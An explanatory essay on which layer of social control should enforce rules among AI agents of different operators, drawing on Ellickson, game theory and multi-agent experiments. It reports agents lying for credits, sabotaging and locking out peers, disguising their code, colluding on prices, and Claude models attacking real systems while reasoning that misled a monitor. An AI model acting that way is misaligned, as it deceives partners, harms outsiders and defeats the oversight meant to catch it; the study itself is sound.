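# Which layer of social control should enforce rules among interacting AI agents

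## Five layers that can enforce a rule, and what is different about AI agents

Sociologists use the term "social control" for everything that holds people to a rule, from a guilty conscience to a prison sentence. Who should supply it is now a question for AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model with tools that takes actions toward a goal on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, spending money or editing files. Its operator is the person or organization that deploys it and sets its instructions. An operator who runs every agent in a system can set the rules and shut down any agent that breaks them. No single operator has that control over agents run by different operators, and such agents have begun to deal with one another. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each and let AI agents trade the employees' belongings for them. If one of those agents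 had lied about the condition of a bicycle, the buyer, the other traders, Anthropic and a court could each have responded.

### The World Cup bite

In his 2016 article *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson uses a soccer match to sort the layers that can enforce a rule. During the 2014 World Cup in Brazil, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini on the shoulder. Suárez had bitten opponents before, so flagrantly that some fans called him "cannibal".

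Several things might have stopped or punished him. Most people have a norm against biting and would feel guilty about breaking it, but Suárez apparently did not. Chiellini could have bitten back, or other players could have roughed Suárez up in later matches, but over the next two years nobody did. Fans and players could gossip about him and shun him, though his nickname suggests the gossip started well before this match, without much effect. Brazilian prosecutors could have charged him and Chiellini could have sued, but neither did.

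FIFA, the private association that runs the World Cup, punished Suárez. None of the four match officials had seen the bite, and the referee, who had seen two players fall, gave Italy a free kick. Two days later FIFA's Disciplinary Committee banned Suárez from FIFA-supervised matches for four months and from Uruguay's next nine internationals, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. He and the affected teams appealed inside FIFA and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, another private body. Nobody took the case to a state court. Ellickson thinks this was better for the players than retaliation on the field, which would have injured more of them and could have led to a feud if the two teams disagreed about when they were even.

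The classification behind the example comes from Ellickson's 1991 book *Order without Law*, a study of cattle disputes in Shasta County, California. It groups controllers by their relation to the act. First-party control is the actor's conscience. Second-party control comes from the person acted upon, who hits back or walks away. Third-party control comes from everybody else, and Ellickson divides it into diffuse social forces (gossip and shunning by people who hold no office), organizations with their own rules, and governments with laws. The book paid little attention to organizations because they mattered little to Shasta County's ranchers, but the 2016 article gives them more attention. This matters for AI agents because so many of them will meet on company-run platforms.

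A rule is also needed to decide which controller handles a case. Ellickson calls this a controller-selecting rule, and it can come from any of the controllers. FIFA's disciplinary code assigns misconduct on the field to FIFA's own committees, and soccer fans broadly agreed that it belonged there. Courts sometimes decline to decide disputes. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Alabama refused to decide whether a seven-year-old should attend a religious or a public school, leaving the decision to the child's married parents. Roller derby skaters take disputes over skating nicknames to the people who keep the private roster of names, but their norms allow a trademark claim against an outsider, such as a filmmaker who uses a skater's nickname.

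AI agents on the open internet have little of this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents that negotiate and post through ad hoc channels, with no shared norms and no mechanism for resolving disputes, and does not count such a network as a society. There, two controllers may punish the same breach, or each may wait for the other to act.

### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose two agents of different operators use the same public data service, which slows down under too many requests. Each agent can keep to a moderate rate or flood the service. The payoffs, with agent A's first, are these:

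| | B keeps to the limit | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A floods** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one point more by flooding, whatever B does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both flood and each earns 1 when each could have earned 2. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, although all are better off if all cooperate. This version is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers now run on language models, as in the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026).

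The problem in the example arises because each agent serves its operator well, not because either is defective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning agents with their operators does not prevent conflict where the operators' interests diverge.

A rule against flooding helps only if flooding stops paying. For an agent that weighs costs against gains, this gives a compliance condition:

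*chance of detection × chance of attribution × sanction > gain from the breach*

Detection means that someone notices the breach. Attribution means that the enforcer can tie it to the right party with the proof it requires. In the game above, the gain from a breach is 1. If half of all breaches are noticed, and the enforcer can attribute half of those to the right agent, the sanction has to exceed 4, which is more than either agent can earn in a round.

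In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) calculated whether penalties would deter intimidation, using numbers from their own experiment. Ten agents, all running on one Grok model, could work, vote, steal and intimidate each other in a simulated town. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, which set an agent's pay, but the offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. Agents reported about one crime in three. If a signed log proved every genuine report, the expected penalty was therefore 0.33 × 1 × 210, or about 69 points. If proof depended on witnesses and succeeded 48.6% of the time, the expected penalty was about 34 points. Both penalties were smaller than the 80-point gain. To exceed it, the report rate would have had to pass 38% with the signed log or 78% with witnesses. Because the expected penalty depends on the report rate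 multiplied by the proof rate, a better log achieves little while most victims don't report.

Each of Ellickson's controllers works on a different part of the condition. Carried over to AI agents, they become five layers:

| Layer | Ellickson's category | How it works among AI agents | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | First-party | Self-regulation: training and instructions restrain the agent, with no outside sanction | Gain, which shrinks in the agent's own reckoning |
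| The injured party | Second-party | Bilateral retaliation: the victim ends trade or strikes back | Sanction |
| Peers | Third-party, diffuse | Other agents report a breach or shun the offender; reputation carries past conduct to future partners | Detection, and the sanction when many partners withdraw |
| An organization | Third-party, organization | A firm, association or platform makes organizational rules, keeps records, fines and expels | Attribution |
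| The law | Third-party, government | Courts and regulators enforce the rules of the state | Sanction, which can reach the operator's assets |

The agent, the injured party and peers exercise informal control, which needs no official enforcer. Organizations and the state exercise formal control under stated rules and procedures.

Self-regulation has an advantage that the table doesn't show. *Non-Legal Sanctions* (Panther 1998), a survey of the economic literature, observes that an internalized norm needs no policing, because the actor who breaks it also imposes the penalty. Detection and attribution are therefore certain, whereas an injured party may know that something harmed it without knowing what. Organizations have the further option of prevention. A platform operator can often block a forbidden action before it takes effect, which leaves no gain for a penalty to outweigh. Deterrence,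 which punishes afterward, works only if the whole inequality holds.

A non-legal sanction also requires that the target have something to lose. Panther, using the legal scholar David Charny's term, says the target has posted a "bond" that the other side can confiscate. The bond may be just the future value of a trading relationship. An agent has posted no bond if it will never meet its victim again and no later partner will hear about its conduct.

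### What can go wrong between agents

A layer that handles one kind of failure well, such as the flooding of a shared service, may be useless against another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers make way for an ambulance by pulling right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These were GPT-3.5 models, which newer models have long since surpassed, but the problem does not depend on weak models, because each followed a good convention. Neither gained from the failure, so there was no incentive for a threat of punishment to outweigh.

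In a conflict, the agents' goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for someone without making anyone else worse off. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. If every assistant does this, nobody can get a table. This is the social dilemma again, and the compliance condition fits it best.

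Collusion is cooperation that should not happen. German gas stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with two sellers, adoption raised margins by 28% at drivers' expense. Sellers who collude have no reason to complain about each other, and retaliation can even sustain the collusion if each seller punishes the other for cutting prices.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the aims of the agents involved. Enforcement raises two further problems. One is harm to outsiders, which can happen without a secret deal. Ellickson concedes that an association can serve its members while harming everyone else, and gives cartels and guilds as examples. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A user lets an agent speed up a slow home connection. The agent spawns copies of itself and consults agents built on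 other companies' models, and together they route the traffic through nearby networks, one of which belongs to a defense contractor. The agents cooperate smoothly and the user is content, but the contractor has no say in the arrangement.

The other is abuse of the enforcement system, because anyone with the power to punish offenders can also punish the innocent. In one study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents of their town among three organizations, made one organization the host and judge, and scripted it to cheat. The host's agents filed 55 false reports against agents of the other two organizations, and the host upheld all 55. Because this outcome was scripted, the study doesn't measure how often real hosts would cheat. It does show that when one party holds the only log, the others cannot contest a conviction.

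### How agents differ from people

The compliance condition assumes that the offender will still be present when the sanction arrives and will mind it, which is mostly true of people.

Agents are easy to copy and replace, which makes it hard to sanction the right one, and sanctioning the wrong one deters nobody. A four-month ban hurt Suárez because he couldn't keep playing under another identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as a fraudulent company dissolves and reopens under a new name. In a story told by Arbel and colleagues, some of the agents in the chain had shut down months before the FBI came to the user's door. Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks that the term "attribution" covers: tying an action to a human owner, and telling one agent from another as a lasting unit with stable goals.

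Operators can also reconfigure an agent between one deal and the next. All ten agents in the simulated town ran on the same model, yet a single one, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. If a few lines of instructions make that much difference, an agent's record is a poor guide to its conduct after someone edits them. (It cuts the other way as well: an operator can mend an offender far more quickly than a prison can.)

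AI agents also act faster than people. FIFA's two days were quick for a human tribunal, but an agent can do a lot of business in that time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that present institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

It is less clear whether punishment works on agents at all. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere in town, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, which was the agent's next turn. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, and its profile made conflict a goal. This evidence comes from one model and essentially one offender, so it cannot settle whether punishment works. Arbel and colleagues expect competent agents to refrain from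 a harmful act if the sanction, on balance, sets back their goals. Anchor's behavior is compatible with that view, because the sanctions reduced its Influence, which it had not been told to pursue.

The effect of milder signals is even less certain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that agents built on language models may respond to disapproval from other agents because they learned from human text, but treats the effect on their later behavior as unknown. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, relies only on explicit rules, detection and sanctions, not on moral or reputational motives.

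Finally, an agent normally has an owner, and owners mind losing money. An enforcer who cannot influence the agent can penalize the operator, who can rewrite the agent's instructions or shut it down. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, since agents make many decisions that no human reviews and so no human can prevent. Sometimes the operator is the offender. The 55 false reports in the simulated town came from the host organization's own code, and the agents that filed them had no choice.

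## Rules an agent applies to itself

"Self-regulation" can refer to an AI agent or to an industry. An agent regulates itself when, for example, it keeps to the limit on a shared data service even though nobody would punish it for exceeding it. An industry regulates itself when firms agree on a code of conduct and promise to follow it without a state regulator forcing them to. One can exist without the other, since a developer may sign a pledge to build honest agents and then ship agents that lie, or ship honest agents without signing anything. Both kinds require outsiders to trust the party that the rule is supposed to bind.

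### How restraint gets into an agent

Most of the rules an agent applies to itself come from training. The developer writes a specification of how the model should behave and trains the model on it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe two recent methods. One teaches the model to reason about the specification while it works on a task. The other adds a training phase on documents about the specification. In one open model, this second method cut a measure of harmful behavior by agents from 54% to 7%.

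The operator then adds a system prompt, which the model reads before each task. It might include a rule such as "Never pay more than $50." Changing the prompt costs far less than retraining the model, and it can make the agent less restrained as well as more restrained.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to put obedience to human law above the operator's wishes. People already use computers to commit crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and capable agents could increasingly commit them themselves. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that someone should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before a government entrusts them with its powers. An agent is not a legal person, so strictly speaking it has no legal duties to obey. *Law-Following AI*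 therefore proposes treating agents as legal actors, which bear duties and answer for breaches without having the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation.

### Why the other side cannot rely on it

A buyer's agent can see the offers and messages a seller's agent sends, but not its system prompt, which the seller can rewrite between messages. The buyer's agent may not know which model is writing, either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that training, prompts and filters around a single agent suit a system in which one party runs every agent. When agents have different owners, a filter protects the owner who installed it, and that owner can switch it off. Third parties can also get around an agent's safeguards. In one set of tests, attackers got past 12 recent defenses against malicious prompts,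 most of them more than 90% of the time.

Checking is hard even for the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models' written reasoning and the training data, which is much more evidence than a trading partner would have. Yet its tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. In July it had accepted the models' claims that they thought the targets were simulated, which it later regretted. When its researchers re-ran parts of the worst case, by Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the network was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor would have missed this case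 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

### Emergence World: shared rules that nobody enforced

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, tested how far restraint goes when little else stands behind the rules. They built a simulated town with more than 40 places and 120 tools, and ran it for 15 days with ten agents at a time. The agents could talk, publish, trade credits and vote on proposals. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson. Their energy ran down constantly, recharging cost credits, and an agent with no energy left died. Each agent met the prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding in three places: a town constitution, its system prompt and the descriptions of the tools themselves. The town had a police station, but a complaint there had no effect, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point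 out. (Agents could vote to sanction or remove an offender with 70% approval, so peers were not entirely powerless.)

Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mix of all four. All five had the same roles, rules and starting resources. The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, a web write-up by the developer, Emergence AI.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Course of events |
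|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | Stable self-government |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | Crime still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | All dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | Crime leveled off when seven agents died |

Whether the agents survived had little to do with whether they followed the rules. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected their energy and never voted. The Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and all survived. Hyland-Wood and colleagues reviewed the logs and report that even in the Grok town, the agents seem to have died from lack of energy rather than violence.

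The Claude town has the best record. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution, though 98% of the votes were in favor, which looks like rubber-stamping. They also lied. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent pleaded with others for credits, typically saying it had none left and would shut down, while the ledger showed that it had some. No other town had as many confirmed lies, but the Grok town had 4 and lasted only about four days, so the daily rates are similar. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that crime had gained the offenders nothing of value, whereas a false plea could bring in credits, which agents needed to survive. The Claude town's clean record therefore only shows that its agents followed rules they had little to gain by breaking.

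For the mixed town, the paper reports 237 crimes, while the web account reports 352. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. The two Claude agents committed 3 crimes in 8,168 actions, while Claude agents committed none in the Claude town. Emergence AI interprets this as peaceful agents picking up bad norms from their neighbors, but three crimes are weak evidence for that. The difference was much larger for Grok agents, whose crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbors held them back. But the Grok agents in the mixed town filled only three of the ten roles, so differences between roles may explain part of the drop.

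Roles clearly mattered among the Gemini agents. Anchor committed only 3 crimes there, but the same profile was the main offender when Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran it on a Grok model. An outsider therefore can't predict what an agent will do from the model or the prompt alone.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcome, but their figures come from a single run of each town. They also used low-cost models, which newer models have since surpassed.

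### Newer models behave better, but unevenly

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. But with the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after a lockout that the agents then reversed.

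Yet Mythos 5 also behaved worst in the September assessment. In a simulated replay of its incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In replays of a different incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported, newer Claude models began the attack in at most 13% of runs, compared with 83% for the original model, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. Training probably explains some of the improvement, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced the self-serving reasoning that had accompanied the attacks. But improvement in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another, and a model that makes peace with its peers can still act recklessly toward outsiders.

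### Promises by a whole industry

An operator that cannot prove its agent's restraint may offer a public commitment instead. The chemical industry tried this on a large scale. Between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms had to set up but not how far they had to cut pollution. Each firm graded its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association expelled nobody for falling short, and antitrust rules limited how hard it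 could punish members.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), measured the program's effect with federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Firms that polluted more than this benchmark were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore more confident that the program did no good than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but only non-members improved faster after 1990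 than before.

Their explanation is that poor performers join to look like good ones (adverse selection) and, once inside, can take the credit without making the effort (moral hazard). A pledge to run honest agents that any operator could sign and nobody checked would have the same weaknesses. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety body, which twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

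Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security program included third-party verification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the program. In King's view, effective programs discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

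### What restraint achieves, and what competition does to it

An agent's own restraint still does things that the other layers cannot. It costs little once the training is done, since it needs no policing. It works before the harmful step and at the agent's own speed. It also survives copying, because a clone of a restrained agent is as restrained as the original. (Shared flaws get copied too. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate they all flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.)

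The greatest advantage of rules an agent applies to itself is that they can cover harms no outside rule can define. Software can block a tool for stealing credits because a call to that tool is easy to recognize, but nobody can list in advance every message that misleads. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that even with all the crime tools blocked, their agents could still have used permitted messages to insult or mislead each other, or to gang up on a third agent. They leave those harms to model training and monitoring. The false pleas for credits in the Claude town were harms of this kind, since the agents made them in ordinary speech.

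But restraint reduces only the value that the agent itself places on a breach, and its operator still gains as much from one. Suppose that, in the shared data service with the same payoffs, an agent meets many others, of which a share *p* keep to the limit. A restrained agent earns 2*p* on average, while an agent that floods earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is one point more whatever the value of *p*. An operator therefore gains by loosening its agent's instructions even when nearly all other agents are restrained, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

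This argument rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. Models tend to defect in social dilemmas when no outside mechanism supports cooperation, and in *Institutional AI* an instruction against price-fixing did little on its own. The mixed town offers some evidence against the argument, since its two Claude agents kept behaving well among badly behaved agents and appear to have been two of the three survivors. But no operator in that town could replace a model that was earning too little. Real operators can, and they may profit more from doing so than from editing a prompt. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in Project Swap, a later trading experiment by Anthropic, the choice of model affected the bargains more than the instructions did.

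Some operators have a reason to restrain their agents even when no one forces them to. Larger and better-known chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, presumably because they had reputations to protect. An operator that can reopen under a new name has less to lose from a bad reputation.

Law-following training would limit the operator's choices, because the agent would refuse unlawful orders. It would not prevent underhanded but legal conduct. It also constrains operators only as long as they cannot get an equally good model without it. A developer that trains its agents to refuse unlawful orders may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless buyers insist on the training or the state requires it.

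## Retaliation by the injured party

An agent that cannot verify its partner's restraint can still stop cooperating. Suppose the two agents on the shared data service will both use it again tomorrow. If A floods the service today, it earns 3 instead of 2. But from tomorrow B can flood it too, and then A earns 1 per round instead of continuing to earn 2. B can do this without a judge or access to A's system prompt. It only has to notice that the service slowed down and know that A was responsible, which is easy while only two agents use the service.

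### How long a relationship must last

After each round, the two agents meet again with probability δ. Suppose B adopts the harshest possible policy, called grim trigger, in which it keeps to the limit until A floods once and then floods in every later round.

If A always keeps to the limit, it can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If A floods, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well if

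2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5 the agents meet twice on average, so even a short relationship can support a rule. The threshold rises with the temptation to flood. If flooding a restrained partner yielded 5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

This calculation assumes that B catches every breach. If B detects and correctly attributes only a quarter of them, A's expected loss from a breach falls by three quarters, and δ has to reach 0.8, or five meetings on average. Slow reactions also raise the required δ. If B takes *k* rounds to respond, A collects the extra point *k* times, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.93.

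*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reports such an effect in prisoner's dilemmas between language models. Mutual cooperation fell substantially when messages took 5 or 10 seconds to arrive, which the paper attributes to agents being able to profit before the other retaliated. Cooperation recovered at longer delays, apparently because agents often returned to cooperating on their own after one defection, and a late response no longer set off a chain of reprisals.

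The agents also must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, nothing deters flooding in round ten. Both will therefore flood in round ten regardless of what happens in round nine, so nothing deters flooding in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is why *CoopEval* used a biased coin flip after each round to decide whether its repeated games continued.

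Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that flood from the first round will keep flooding, since neither gains by stopping alone. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that both people and language models struggle to restore trust after a betrayal, and a mistake can look just like a betrayal.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

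Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder, because a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and with the data service's payoffs it deters breaches at the same threshold of 0.5.

Now suppose both agents use tit-for-tat and A floods once by accident, perhaps because a fault made it send every request several times.

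| Round | 1 | 2 (A's mistake) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | keeps to limit | floods | keeps to limit | floods | keeps to limit |
| **B** | keeps to limit | keeps to limit | floods | keeps to limit | floods |

Each agent is now punishing the other for the previous punishment. The alternation goes on until a second mistake. If that mistake makes the agent whose turn it is to flood hold back, both return to cooperation. If it makes the other agent flood, both flood, and they continue until a third mistake. These two outcomes are equally likely, and any mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual flooding starts the alternation again. Over a long series, the pair therefore spends half its rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter flooding. Alternation pays 1.5 on average, since each agent gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next. The overall average is

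½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5

Two agents choosing by coin toss would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer slows the pair's decline to this long-run average but doesn't raise the average. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds the same fragility in whole populations. Among players who follow fixed rules and react only to the partner's last move, repetition strongly favors cooperation when nobody errs, but any error at all removes this advantage.

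### Forgiveness, deposits and hostages

One remedy is to forgive some breaches. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes generous tit-for-tat, in which an agent responds to a defection by cooperating 10% of the time. If both agents use this strategy, an accidental flood leads to an average of about ten rounds in which one agent floods and the other doesn't, counting the accident itself, before both cooperate again. If accidents are rare, the average payoff stays close to 2.

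Too much forgiveness lets a partner profit from deliberate breaches. A breach gains the offender 1 point now. If the victim retaliates while the offender goes back to cooperating, the offender gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. If the victim forgives with probability *g*, the offender's expected loss is 2δ(1 − *g*), which must be at least 1 to deter the breach. An agent can therefore forgive up to 44% of breaches when δ is 0.9, 17% when δ is 0.6, and none when δ is 0.5. Agents with a short future together can forgive the fewest mistakes.

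Agents that expect never to meet again have no future trade to lose, so they need to put something else at risk, such as a deposit. On the data service, the deposit must be at least 4 if the victim catches and proves a quarter of breaches. If the two agents also have an even chance of meeting again after each round, the threat of losing future trade reduces the required deposit to 3. Deposits also help against an operator that leaves and returns under a new name, since the old deposit stays behind and the new agent has to post its own.

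An injured party that can keep the deposit has a reason to claim an injury. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) addresses this problem in explaining how firms use "hostages" to make promises believable. A buyer might want a supplier to build equipment that is useless for any other customer, and the supplier will hesitate unless the buyer also has something to lose. A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but not to the side that holds it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the one that the captor would be less tempted to keep. Agents could get the same effect from a payment program that destroys a forfeited deposit instead of paying it to the victim. That removes the profit from a false accusation, though a competitor may still want a rival to lose money. Otherwise, a third party has to hold the deposit and decide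 who gets it, which leaves part of the enforcement to an organization.

### How language models play repeated games

Studies of older models disagree about how forgiving those models were. Fontana and colleagues (2025), cited in *CoopEval*, found that early models retaliated less and forgave more than people do, but Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models often stopped forgiving after a defection. Differences between developers may explain some of the disagreement. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the quickest to make peace.

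In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 more recent models, mostly in games with a known length of ten rounds. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated, and how often it did so right after its opponent had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | In the last round |
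|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The Claude and Gemini models clearly respond to retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine, then defected every time in round ten, when nobody could punish it. The threat evidently did much of the work there. The Claude models mostly kept cooperating when the threat was gone, which suggests that some of their restraint came from training. Retaliation has almost nothing to work on in GPT-5 Nano, since it defected whatever its opponent did. (OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time overall.)

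None of these models forgave much. A player that forgives 4.5% of defections needs about 22 rounds on average to end a feud, more than twice the length of these games. Affonso still regards the Claude models' forgiveness as enough to prevent a permanent feud. The rates may understate how often the models would forgive an honest partner, because they cover all opponents, including programs that always defect and that a model has no reason to forgive. The figures for the strongest models also come from a single trial of each pairing, so small differences between them mean little.

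An agent can't safely assume that a developer's next model will respond like the last one, either. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations of Google's Flash models.

Feuds also depend on how much an agent remembers. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, far above the threshold of 0.5. Without any record of past moves, the models mostly defected, as theory predicts when nobody can respond to a breach. A record of two rounds raised cooperation sharply, but longer records lowered it again in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations,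 cooperation stayed at 95% or more whatever the length of the record.

The content of the record seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one full of cooperation, the models cooperated much more. Retaliation adds defections to the history, which then makes the models more likely to defect. Training can reduce this effect. Mistral-7B had shown it in all four games, but after training on examples of reasoning about the long run, it cooperated between 15 and 79 percentage points more with the 80-round record. These are fairly small models, though, and an operator whose agent keeps complete logs of its dealings should at least check whether past defections in those logs make its own model defect more.

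Agents can also talk, which should help them tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with 10% of their moves flipped at random. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then took turns punishing each other, as in the table of tit-for-tat moves, and both defected in every round from round 20 on. When agents with ordinary instructions could send messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%.

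But messages also helped liars. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate and passed off some deliberate defections as accidents. Deceiving a single partner gained them little, because the partner stopped cooperating. Deception worked much better in a group of four that had to maintain a common resource. A lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 7.13 points per round with messages and 3.76 without, while the others each earned only 1.38 with messages and 2.14 without. They could not shut the deceiver out without letting the resource decay for everyone. The data service would have the same problem with a hundred users. An agent that floods it in retaliation hits 98 bystanders along with the offender, and some of them may flood it in return.

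### A feud with no offender

Retaliation as a form of enforcement assumes that somebody broke a rule or made a mistake. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program in different languages, nobody had done either at the start, because each agent was only following its own instruction. Yet every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Some agents disguised their programs as another agent's, which is especially harmful in a feud because the victim may retaliate against the wrong party.

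Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and sorted the endings into four groups. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a way out. The remaining episodes reached no settlement. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, so only two or three ended differently. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved.

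The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They explained this in messages or shared files, apologized, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide. This was sensible, since retaliation could not have made the three instructions compatible. Agents with different owners might find it harder to agree, because these three all ran on the same model and did not represent competing businesses.

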